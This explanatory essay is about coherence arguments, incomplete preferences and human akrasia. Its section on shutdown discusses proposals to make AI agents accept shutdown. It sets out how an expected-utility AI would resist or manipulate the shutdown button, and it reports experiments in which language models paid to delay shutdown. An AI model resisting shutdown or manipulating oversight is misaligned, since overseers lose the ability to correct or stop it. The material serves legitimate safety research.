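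Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a sketch that they hope someone else will make rigorous, and they list several weak points. One is that John and David are short-sighted when they trade, but signing a contract takes foresight. They accept a pizza only if they like it better than the one they have, never because they could later exchange it for something else. The combination makes sense if a designer, evolution, or a training process sets in advance the preferences of an agent that doesn't plan.

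If the members do plan, they should value each pizza partly for what they can trade it for. Mushroom is worth a lot to John and David when vegetarians keep offering sausage for it. That value falls as their time for trading runs out, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. The contract would therefore have to commit them to a policy for responding to events instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas.

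The members may also disagree about which offers will come. Suppose John is sure that a mushroom start will bring an anchovy offer, while David puts the chance at one in eight. If John gives up his veto for certain, he will want David to give up his with a probability of at least one half, but David won't go above one quarter, so no contract of this form suits both. Wentworth and Lorell note that people with different beliefs can also bet with each other or sell each other insurance, which might make a deal possible.

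### When the parts fail to agree

Even when a good contract exists, the parties have a reason to break it. Suppose every offer is certain to come, and John and David each decide separately whether to use their veto.

| | John keeps his veto | John gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| David keeps his veto | David 2, John 1.5 | David 3, John 1 |
| David gives it up | David 1.5, John 2.5 | David 2.5, John 2 |

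Whatever John does, David gains half a unit by keeping his veto, and the same is true of John. But if both keep their vetoes, both do worse than if both gave them up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and to escape it they need a way to make their promises binding or some other reason to trust each other.

The woman with the alarm may be in this position. Running three mornings a week and sleeping undisturbed on the others would satisfy both her evening and morning preferences better than setting an alarm every night and silencing it. She can make that plan in the evening, but nothing forces her to follow it at six in the morning.

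A reader of the essay raised two more obstacles. Contracts may cost more to draw up than they are worth, and private information can prevent a deal even when contracts are free. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what a good is worth to themselves, and either could turn out to value it more. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can make them trade exactly when the buyer values the good more, if both are free to walk away, each reports whatever serves them best, and no outsider puts in money. Each has a reason to misstate what the good is worth to them, so some worthwhile trades fail. David could likewise exaggerate his love of anchovy to lower the probability that he gives up his veto.

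These obstacles explain well why gains remain unexploited among people and firms. Wentworth and Lorell argue that anyone able to arrange a market's missing contracts could charge for doing so, and they ask why economists who think markets have no overall utility function aren't rich. The difficulty of bargaining would answer that question. Bargaining might be much easier inside one AI system, because its parts may be able to inspect each other, or its developers may be able to inspect them. The trouble humans have in striking such bargains is therefore weak evidence that an AI would have the same trouble.

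### Remembering what one has turned down

Elliott Thornley's 2023 essay against coherence theorems describes a different way for an agent to avoid losses, one that requires no contract. He reviews the results that AI safety writers cite as proof that agents must maximize expected utility or lose out. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, but like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, it has nothing to do with losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they put no limit on what the agent wants.

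The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. The coherence argument therefore depends heavily on the money pump for completeness.

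The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested that money pump in 1997. It works like the pizza example, in which an agent that accepts any trade it has no preference against loses a cent over two swaps. Here the agent trades the egg for the album, then gives up the album and a dollar to get the egg back, even though it knew both offers from the start.

The agent could have declined either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley therefore suggests a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. It may still swap the egg for the album. It will not then accept the egg minus a dollar, because it has already turned down the egg, so it keeps the album.

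Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent choose what it likes less if the agent has transitive preferences, knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and it prefers B. The rule could force it to take C only if B were worse than A. But then C, being worse than B, would also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A.

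The rule applies only to options the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't cover a mirror image of Chang's pump, known as the single-sweetening pump. The agent can take the egg now, or wait and then choose between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Taking the egg now is a mistake, because the agent could have had the egg and a dollar. The rule permits this mistake because the agent hasn't turned anything down yet. If the agent expects to choose the album after waiting, it has no preference for waiting either. To avoid this loss, the agent has to compare whole plans.

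### A rule for choosing plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a rule for choosing with incomplete preferences and proves that an agent following it is invulnerable. This means that no series of offers can force the agent into a sure loss, and that it never voluntarily accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under the rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers at each point only the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences, which excludes any plan that is worse than another available one. It may follow any of these plans that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point.

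The prisoner's dilemma table lists John and David's four possible plans, and we can treat the committee as preferring one plan to another when it is better for both men. The rule then excludes keeping both vetoes, which is worse for both than giving both up. The other three plans remain acceptable, including the two in which only one man gives up his veto. The rule therefore prevents waste but doesn't settle whose tastes should count for more. When the anchovy offer comes only a quarter of the time, no fixed plan is better for both than keeping the vetoes. Petersen's proofs cover situations with finitely many plans, so the committee would gain the extra 0.125 only if tossing a coin were one of its options.

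Petersen thinks Wentworth and Lorell's committee loses because it looks only one step ahead and gives up the pizza it has only for something it prefers. With a different way of choosing, the same incomplete preferences need not make it lose.

The proofs assume much less about preferences than expected utility theory. Preferences may be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which every option is at least as good as the one before and at least one is strictly better. The agent must also have precise probabilities and know the structure of the choices ahead. Petersen proves the result for agents that make a fresh plan at every step, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they intend to do afterwards. He proves it without that restriction for agents that work backwards from their predicted later choices. Agents that stick to their first plan are invulnerable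 almost by definition.

### Has an agent with a plan acquired a utility function?

Wentworth read the proofs but was not convinced that they answered his argument. As he understood the rule, the agent picks one of the acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. He thought the agent therefore still completes its preferences, but does so at the very beginning.

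The pizza example supports his claim about behaviour. An agent that maximized the sum of John's and David's utilities would give up both vetoes, since that plan has the highest total, 4.5. An agent that cared mostly about David would give up only John's veto. Each of the three acceptable plans is what some maximizer would choose, so someone who watches the committee carry out one of them can't tell the committee from that maximizer.

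Petersen replied that the plan an agent happens to choose reveals little about which plans it would have accepted. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it still doesn't prefer the hay, and tomorrow it might walk to the water.

He also gave a case in which a utility function that fits the agent's choices in one environment wrongly predicts them in another. When the options are the egg, the egg plus a dollar, and the album, the agent will never take the plain egg but might take either of the others. A maximizer that is indifferent between the album and the egg plus a dollar would do the same. When the options are the egg plus a dollar, the album, and the album plus a dollar, that maximizer must take the album plus a dollar, but the agent with incomplete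 preferences might still take the egg plus a dollar.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both hold that an agent that can plan will not let vetoes block outcomes that all its parts want, and that in any one environment it will often behave like a maximizer. They disagree about whether this amounts to having a utility function. It does not under the definition of strong coherence, which requires one fixed function, because Petersen's agent would need different functions in different environments. But the argument about contracts could still be right about agents that can bind themselves permanently and expect to face one long series of connected choices, since their whole lifetime is a single environment.

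One reader argued that if an agent with complete preferences could have produced any given series of choices, developers might as well build that agent. Another thought that complete preferences would usually be simpler for an equally powerful agent. These arguments may be reasons to expect developers or training to produce complete preferences, but they don't show that an agent without them would lose anything.

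Petersen concedes that when an agent meets options it never imagined, planning can sometimes make it act as if it had a preference it lacks. Suppose the agent turns down the egg plus a dollar and takes the album. A stranger then unexpectedly offers the plain egg for the album. The agent has no preference between the two, but it has already turned down something better than the plain egg, so it must keep the album. Petersen calls this trammelling, and the worry is that enough surprises would eventually settle every choice.

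He proves that they wouldn't, under certain conditions. The options must divide into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The egg with and without a dollar would form one class, and the album with and without a dollar another. The proof also assumes transitive preferences and no chance events. However many surprises the agent meets, it can then still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes, roughly because the best option in each class is never ruled out. The pizzas don't divide into such classes, because John and David can jointly compare cheese with mushroom and cheese with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to their committee, though it does fit the use Thornley has in mind for incomplete preferences.

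### Incomplete preferences as an off switch

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay in response to Thornley's competition entry, which proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI that doesn't resist shutdown. The proposal fails if capable agents complete their preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell concluded that it would need a way around their argument.

Thornley set out the proposal at length in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). The aim is an agent that shuts down when people want it to and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Complete preferences make this difficult. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down today and shutting down tomorrow. If it finds a way to achieve slightly more tomorrow, it will prefer tomorrow, and it has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button today. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about preferences and planning,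 an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to keep it that way, and one with the opposite preference will try to get the button pressed.

An agent with a missing preference doesn't react to small improvements in this way. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible courses of events up to shutdown) of the same length. Such an agent may prefer making five paperclips to making four if shutdown comes at noon in both cases, but it has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends at one o'clock.

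Wentworth worried that an agent combining this with Petersen's rule might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop people from pressing it. Another commenter described an agent that lets itself go inactive after arranging to come back under better conditions. It would pass through a state it can't compare with its present one to reach a state it prefers, much as an agent might trade the egg for the album on the way to the egg plus a dollar. Petersen answered that his rule still allows the agent to stop at the album, and that Thornley's proposal has further conditions to prevent manipulation of the button. But he had not yet worked out formally how an agent that satisfied all of them would behave.

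Thornley answers that an agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed shutdown times. Every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the agent is always choosing between lotteries over the same possible shutdown times. Thornley adds a condition that he expects any competent agent to meet: if it has no preference between several prizes, it won't give anything up to change their odds. For example, someone with no preference between the free ice cream flavors on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel toward pistachio. So an agent with no preference between shutdown times won't give anything up to make a later shutdown more likely.

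Thornley gives the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with one paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping later with three. If it resists, it uses up a paperclip to reverse the odds, so it has a 10% chance of stopping early with none and a 90% chance of stopping later with two. A maximizer of expected paperclips resists, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each stopping time. It allows shutdown because that gives it one more paperclip whether it stops early or later.

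With some further assumptions, the agent follows a simple formula. When options X and Y both give a positive probability to every length in a set L and to no others, it chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where the sums run over the lengths l in L, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that length. This is like expected utility but without the probabilities of the different lengths. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

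The formula ranks nearly every pair of options that a deployed agent would meet, so in practice the agent's preferences are almost complete. But the agent still can't be an expected utility maximizer, because that would require it to consider how likely each length was. An agent could therefore fill most of the gaps in its preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell predict, and remain willing to shut down, as long as it used this formula to fill them. The proof covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up and brings no benefit at any given length, so it would not apply if resisting shutdown also gave the agent more paperclips before an early shutdown.

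### What it costs, and whether training can do it

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he compares Thornley's agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had anticipated a similar comparison, with a driver who refuses to pay a shady character $10 to protect a car. Thornley says the driver makes a mistake because the driver prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one, whereas the agent has no preference between a long and a short trajectory.

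That defends the agent against the charge of inconsistency, but Thorstad's complaint also concerns the people who use it. In his example, a game lasts two steps, and the agent can press a button that adds three more. An ideally trained agent presses it half the time, no matter how many extra coins the longer game contains. Its owner may lose a great deal as a result, even though the agent loses nothing by its own preferences. Developers would then have a reason to train the agent to have the preferences it lacks, even if the agent had no reason of its own to acquire them.

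Thorstad also questions whether an agent needs incomplete preferences to accept shutdown. Thornley's theorem about the button describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI with complete preferences might accept shutdown because it takes an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, or because it cares about doing what people ask. This depends on the AI having learned to care about such things, which many people who worry about shutdown doubt.

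*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a formal paper from December 2025, argues that an AI assistant must allow for the people it serves having incomplete preferences, and must give a shutdown command strict priority over every other task. Like incompleteness, strict priority departs from expected utility theory. It breaks the continuity axiom, because no amount of success at other tasks could outweigh even a small chance of disobeying the command. The incomplete preferences are the human's, so this approach doesn't depend on the AI keeping gaps in its own.

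Researchers have begun to test whether training can produce the pattern that Thornley wants. Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks on grids they hadn't seen before and to language models. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds, and in round i the reward for a coin of value c is

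λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number below 1 (Cullen and colleagues set it at 0.9 for the grid agents), a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the greatest coin value the agent could collect in a round of that length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one in its first two rounds. In the third round, choosing the short one again multiplies its reward by 0.9, and choosing the long one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by picking a length at random and then collecting as many coins as that length allows.

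Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on how evenly they chose between lengths and on the share they collected of the coins available at their chosen length. On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 on both measures. Their coin scores were 11% or 18% higher than those of conventionally trained agents, depending on the training algorithm. A language model that chose from written lists of actions scored 0.96 for evenness and a perfect 1.0 for coins.

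These scores show that training can make a model choose arbitrarily between lengths, but not that it would refuse to pay for a later shutdown, which Thornley's argument requires. The team tested this separately by giving language models the chance to pay to influence when shutdown came, a situation unlike their training. According to the online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, after training the average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. A model that pays with a probability of 0.3 is still well short of one that never pays. The tests also leave Soares's prediction about more capable agents untested, because none of the actions the experimenters offered was a lasting change to the model's own preferences.

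## Explanations of why people act against their own judgment

Wentworth's committee models how a divided mind could choose. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to explain why people actually turn off the alarm, and they disagree about whether a person has parts at all. The disagreement matters to the argument about AI because humans could be a precedent for either a capable mind with lasting conflicts among its goals or one with a single set of goals and poor control over its actions.

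### Bids for action

Kaj Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, explains akrasia in detail in terms of subagents. Sotala uses a modest definition of coherence: a coherent agent switches to a better strategy for achieving its goals when it becomes aware of one. People often meet this standard. If someone points out that doing your chores in a different order would save time, you will probably change the order. Sotala wants to explain why people sometimes see a better course and still don't take it.

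He starts from the fact that different brain systems can send the muscles conflicting commands, but only one can go through at a time. In a model he takes from neuroscience, the systems compete in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Each system sends bids for or against an action. Signals loop back from the basal ganglia and inhibit the losing systems, which strengthens the leading bid until one action is dominant enough to go ahead.

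He illustrates this with a diner in Jurassic Park. During a quiet meal, the hunger system's bids win, which inhibits the threat system and keeps it from sending the diner running out of the room for no reason. When two velociraptors come through the window, the threat system becomes much more active. Its bid now wins, the hunger system is inhibited instead, and the diner runs.

The phone example is closer to ordinary akrasia. Someone gets into the habit of looking at social media whenever they are bored. Boredom is the cue, and finding something interesting is the reward. They notice that their mind used to wander and come up with ideas when they were bored, and they judge that this was more valuable. But each look still brings a little satisfaction, which strengthens the habit. They resist for a while, the urge grows, and they look anyway.

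Suppose they try to replace the habit with smiling, attending to pleasant sensations in the body and letting the mind wander. At first the old habit's bids are stronger, and the phone is often in their hand before they remember the plan. This is why some programmes for changing habits begin with several weeks of just noticing the urge. Once the person notices it, slower planning systems can add their own bids for the new response. If that response feels better, learning gives its bids more weight, and eventually it wins without help from planning.

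### Why habits beat plans

Sotala relies here on a 2010 review by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and colleagues, who distinguish two ways in which the brain controls behaviour. Goal-directed control compares the value of predicted outcomes, which is flexible but slow. Habitual control responds directly to a cue, which is fast but inflexible. An experienced driver can steer and change gear by habit while holding a conversation, but switches to goal-directed control when someone steps into the road. Long practice, predictable surroundings and stress favour habit. Rats under chronic stress, for example, become insensitive to changes in the value of the outcomes of their actions. The review also describes a proposal that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's predictions are and lets the more accurate one direct behaviour.

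On that proposal, a habit can win for a good reason. The phone has delivered a small reward hundreds of times, and occasionally an article better than anything the person would have thought of, while the benefits of letting the mind wander are remote and may never arrive. Sotala therefore argues that people who keep a supposedly bad habit do not actually know it is bad. Some of their subsystems predict that changing would be an improvement, but others still do not, so the mind as a whole keeps the old behaviour.

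Some subsystems have much more influence over behavior than others. Sotala borrows the idea of a protector from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a group of interacting parts. A protector is a routine that keeps a person out of situations like one that was once disastrous, and it can override both planning and ordinary habits. Sotala gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. When he is an adult, one protector makes him say yes to every request, which leaves him no time for himself. Saying no still feels dangerous, so a second protector develops that keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises.

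Eric's routines together solve his problem, but with serious drawbacks. His planning system might have found a better solution, but it has no access to what the protectors are guarding against and can't overrule them. Sotala thinks most people end up with a milder version of this and get by. He also thinks therapy can help by bringing back the original memory, so that a protector can become less active if the danger has passed.

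In Sotala's account, akrasia is disagreement among subagents about what to do. Sotala concludes that people can change a behaviour when the mind as a whole considers the new behaviour likely enough to be better, no heavily weighted subagent blocks it, and the person has enough slack in their life to try it.

Some parts of this account have better evidence than others. Experiments on animals and people support the distinction between habit and planning, although Sotala notes that neuroscientists only partly understand what happens in the brain when someone gives in to an urge. The idea of protectors comes from therapy, and Eric is an invented example. In the discussion under the essay, Sotala described the series it belongs to as a first rough sketch of an intuitive model.

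### Professor Challenger

Sotala also quotes a passage from *The Society of Mind* by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky was trying to work on a problem but getting bored and sleepy. He imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his anger kept him working for a while, even though Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. According to Minsky, the part of his mind responsible for work had used anger to hold off sleep.

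Minsky argues that people have to deceive themselves to stay awake because direct control over such urges would be fatal. If the part of the mind responsible for work could switch off sleep, people would quickly wear out their bodies, and a species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon be extinct. He infers that evolution removed the direct connections between the parts and left only roundabout ones, such as fantasies and promises of a reward once the work is done. These methods often fail, because people don't always keep the bargains they make with themselves.

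If Minsky is right, poor self-control protects people from something worse, because a part of the mind that could bind the others could also starve them. This would help to explain why human minds have not made the contracts that Wentworth and Lorell expect from capable agents. But Minsky infers the missing connections from the behaviour and has no independent evidence for them. His argument also depends on having a body that needs food and rest.

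### An implicit utility calculation

Sotala describes the bidding between subsystems as an implicit expected utility calculation. The strength of a bid depends partly on the subsystem's estimate of how likely its action is to be the best one. The mind then gives more weight to subsystems with more important concerns, such as immediate survival over creative exploration. An expected utility maximizer also weights probabilities by importance, roughly speaking, so the bidding model is not straightforward evidence against coherence.

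Suppose a planning system assigns a 90% chance to speaking up in a meeting being best, and a protector assigns a 20% chance to staying quiet being best. If the protector has ten times the weight, staying quiet scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 and speaking up scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the person stays quiet. They leave the meeting feeling that they acted against their judgment, but an agent that cared ten times as much about avoiding humiliation as about making a good point would have done the same.

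This still falls short of strong coherence. The weights vary with the situation and shift towards habit under stress, so no single fixed utility function describes the choices. Sotala also says that evolution and culture set the weights in ways that promote genetic fitness on average. A person's choices could therefore promote genetic fitness and still be bad by the person's own standards.

The model also comes close to Socrates' position that nobody acts against their own judgment. If the mind's overall judgment is whichever bid wins, then akrasia in the strict sense never happens, and the woman with the alarm is wrong about what she judges best. Like Shah's utility function, such a model can fit any behaviour after the fact. Researchers can use it to predict behaviour only when they can tell in advance which bids will gain weight, as they can to some extent when a person is under stress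 or has long practice at something.

### Bargaining with later selves

Sotala's subagents compete at the same moment. The psychiatrist George Ainslie instead describes a conflict between a person's successive selves, who want different things because they are at different distances in time from the same rewards.

Everyone values a reward less if they have to wait for it. Ainslie holds that the value falls along a hyperbola, steeply at first and then ever more gently. A simple version of the formula is

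value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose someone can choose between 50 on day ten and 80 on day eleven. The table shows how much they value each option on two different days.

| Day of choice | Value of 50 on day ten | Value of 80 on day eleven | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day zero | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 80/12 ≈ 6.7 | 80 |
| Day ten | 50/1 = 50 | 80/2 = 40 | 50 |

Only the date differs between the two choices. When both amounts are far in the future, one extra day of waiting makes little difference, and the person prefers the larger amount. When the smaller amount is available immediately, the extra day halves the value of the larger one, and the person prefers the smaller. With these numbers, the preference switches sixteen hours before the 50 is due.

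If the formula counts hours instead of days, the same numbers apply to the alarm example. Suppose staying in bed is worth 50 at six o'clock and the run is worth 80 at seven. At eleven the night before, staying in bed is worth 50/8 ≈ 6.3 and the run is worth 80/9 ≈ 8.9, so she sets the alarm. Her preference switches at twenty past five, while she is asleep, and by six staying in bed is worth 50 and the run is worth 40.

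The standard economic model rules this out. *Behavioural Decision Theory* (2013), a set of lecture slides, explains that the model uses exponential discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. With a factor of 0.5, a reward of 80 tomorrow is worth 40 today, so a person prefers 50 now. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth 72, so the person prefers to wait. Delaying both rewards equally reduces their values in the same proportion, so neither preference changes. An exponential discounter may be very impatient, but their ranking of plans stays the same as time passes.

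People who discount hyperbolically can still learn to wait. In Ainslie's *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, the most effective method is to see similar choices over time as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the choice between 50 today and 80 tomorrow comes up on five days in a row. Today's self would most like to take the 50 now and have all the later selves wait, which would be worth 126 to it. But if today's choice sets a precedent for the others, the only realistic options are to take the 50 every time or to wait every time. Taking it every time is worth

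50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 114

and waiting every time is worth

80 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 116

so it is now better to wait, although on any single day the 50 would win. An exponential discounter gains nothing by grouping choices in this way, because the group has the same ranking as each of its members.

John and David needed some way of making their promises binding. In Ainslie's account, people keep such promises because they fear that one lapse will lead to more. This works only while they believe that today's choice predicts tomorrow's. If the woman can tell herself that this morning is an exception, because it is raining or she went to bed late, then she misses only one run by staying in bed. Ainslie thinks that people can therefore be only partly consistent, and that the method has compulsive side effects. A dieter who treats every mouthful as a precedent may be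 unable to eat a slice of cake at their child's birthday party.

Ainslie compares the resulting self to a market, in which order emerges from many transactions without anyone directing it. He acknowledges in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012) that the hypothesis has taken its proponents "beyond both documented fact and common sense", though he considers the discount curves well established. He also grants that people experience themselves as basically a single person, even if they sometimes talk of arguing with themselves.

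*Akrasia as a collective action problem*, an online essay, describes almost the same conflict in economic terms. Its example is Maud, who sets her alarm for six and keeps pressing the snooze button. The Maud who has to get up bears all the discomfort, while the Mauds later in the day get the benefits. Sleeping in is like pollution, which benefits a factory but harms its neighbours. Maud can use willpower, which the essay compares to a government ban, or she can offer her morning self a hot shower or one late morning a week. She can also ask a friend to hold her to the plan. Relying on a friend differs from Ainslie's bargain because it doesn't depend on what Maud believes about her own future behaviour.

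### One judgment or two

Philosophers have mostly asked how akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment, is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. M. Hare thought it was impossible because the purpose of a judgment such as "I ought to get up" is to guide action, so anyone who sincerely accepts it will get up if they can. On his view, a person who stays in bed either is psychologically unable to get up or means only that other people would say they should. Against Hare, the encyclopedia cites J. L. Austin's example of a guest at a college dinner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest. The guest is not acting on an irresistible urge. Austin observed that people often give in to temptation calmly, and even with finesse.

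In 1970, Donald Davidson tried to explain, without dividing the mind into parts, how akrasia (acting against one's own judgment) is possible. He began with two principles. The first is that if someone judges one action better than another, they want to do it more. The second is that if someone wants to do one action more than another and believes they are free to do either, they will do the one they want more if they do either intentionally. Together, these principles seem to rule out akrasia.

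Davidson addresses this by distinguishing the conditional judgment that, in light of all the considerations, running is better than staying in bed from the unconditional judgment that running is better. The encyclopedia compares this to Hercule Poirot, who can observe that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. The woman with the alarm has made only the conditional judgment, and Davidson's two principles apply only to the unconditional one. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational because she violates the principle that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the available reasons.

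Many philosophers think this leaves out real cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that it would be best to abstain but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to have reached an unconditional judgment and to be acting against it, which Davidson's principles don't allow. Alfred Mele drops the tight connection between judgment and desire. He holds that a person can want something more strongly than their own evaluation of it would justify, especially when the reward is close. This fits Ainslie's curves well, but it makes it harder to say how akrasia differs from compulsion.

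Jeff Sebo, in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, does divide a person into parts, but these are sides of a personality rather than brain systems. Suppose someone cares slightly more about their career when at work and slightly more about their family when at home. Their work self and family self have to share a life, so they settle on a compromise, which the person expresses by saying "I value work and family equally". This describes the person on average across situations, but it may not be accurate in any one of them.

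At home in the morning, such a person may judge that leaving at nine is best for them as a whole, and that leaving at ten is best for the part now in control. If they leave at ten, they act on a judgment about what is best, but against a more comprehensive one. Sebo thinks this explains why akrasia feels so confusing. People assume the average self is acting, so the action looks irrational or compulsive to them, when the part in control was doing what it thought best.

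Sebo therefore holds that akratic action is often irrational, because each self usually needs the others' cooperation, but not always. Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion without dividing the person into parts. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always believed that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry and discounts her growing sadness and restlessness whenever she reconsiders the question. If she impulsively quits, she acts against her judgment, but her feelings may have reflected good reasons that she left out of that judgment. An agent that always obeyed its explicit judgment would be more consistent than Emily, but in her position it would stay in the programme even if it had good reasons to leave.

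### Whether the parts are agents

A common objection to subagents is that they explain nothing. If a brain process is only a rule that connects a trigger to a response, calling it an agent adds goals and beliefs that the explanation doesn't need. A reader of *Akrasia as a collective action problem* accepted that groups of neurons compete, for instance over how to see an ambiguous drawing of a cube, but objected that nobody would credit those groups with the ability to negotiate. Another reader thought that any conscious subagents people have must be very stupid, and that a person is more likely to be one agent who follows a list of rules.

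Edmund Henden makes the objection in more detail in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* (2004). He argues against Davidson, among others, who changed his view and claimed in 1982 that irrationality requires a divided mind. Davidson wanted to explain how a desire can cause an action without being a good reason for it. This is easy to understand when two people are involved. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to enter my garden, and you come in to look at it, my desire caused your action but was not your reason for it. Davidson proposed that something similar happens between the parts of one mind. Henden replies that the example shows only that a desire can have effects indirectly. A craving for wine can cause a person to drink by first causing them to ignore the principle that they should do what they judge best, and both steps can take place in an undivided mind.

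Henden also considers the idea that the parts are rational planners with strategies of their own. He finds it unclear how such a part could plan to keep a person from following their better judgment if the part comes into existence only once that judgment has failed. Other critics he cites add that a planning part would have to be rational or irrational, which raises the original question again about the part itself.

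He thinks three familiar mechanisms explain most cases. An attractive feature of one option may capture a person's attention, as when a drinker thinks of how calming the wine will be. A nearby reward may attract them more than a distant one. Or they may give in to end the unpleasant feeling of conflict, as when a smoker who is trying to quit accepts a cigarette. None of these mechanisms requires a divided mind. Henden cautions that someone whose preference reverses as a reward approaches may simply have changed their mind, in which case they are not acting against their judgment. This caution also applies to Ainslie's account.

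Sotala conceded much of this in the discussion under *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, agreeing that many subagents could come from a single kind of program acting on contradictory beliefs or goals, and saying that he did not know how to test one possibility against the other. Keeping the word "subagent" has a practical benefit, because Eric's second protector is easier to understand and predict if one thinks of it as trying to prevent the trouble the first one causes. Similarly, it is easier to predict a chess program's moves by asking what it is trying to capture than by tracing its code. But the same description would fit a set of learned responses, so its usefulness is not evidence that the parts could make a deal.

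Wentworth and Lorell's argument about bargaining requires parties that can work out what they would gain from a contract, or a designer or training process that does it for them. If a person's parts are only habits and triggers, they can't negotiate, so their conflicts could last a lifetime. Those conflicts would then be little evidence about a mind whose parts could plan, or whose developers could rewrite them.

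### Inconsistent preferences and missing ones

Akrasia differs from incomplete preferences, though writers who discuss subagents sometimes treat them as aspects of the same thing. The committee in *Why Subagents?* has incomplete preferences but never loses anything through a cycle of choices, whereas the woman with the alarm does. Suppose her hotel charges a dollar to book a wake-up call and another dollar to cancel one by phone. She books the call at night, cancels it when the phone rings at six, and goes back to sleep, two dollars poorer and with her sleep interrupted. Her strategy is dominated because, by both her evening and her morning preferences, she would have been better off never booking the call.

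She would also fail the sweetening test for gaps in preference. An agent with no preference between running and sleeping would have no reason to pay for either. She pays a dollar at night for the run and a dollar in the morning for the sleep, so she has a definite preference each time, and the two are opposed. If Davidson or Bratman is right that she still judges the run to be better at six, her judgment has no gap either, because she has a single ranking that she fails to act on.

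A trader can exploit the person who discounts hyperbolically in much the same way. Suppose they hold a claim to 50 on day ten. On day zero the trader offers to exchange it for a claim to 80 on day eleven, for a fee of 2. They value the first claim at about 4.5 and the second at about 6.7, so they accept. On day ten the trader offers them 50 immediately in return for the 80, for a fee of 9. They now value the 80 at 40, and the trade gives them 41 after the fee, so they accept again. They end up with their original 50 but have lost 11 in fees. In a committee with vetoes, a member who wanted the money as early as possible would have blocked the first exchange.

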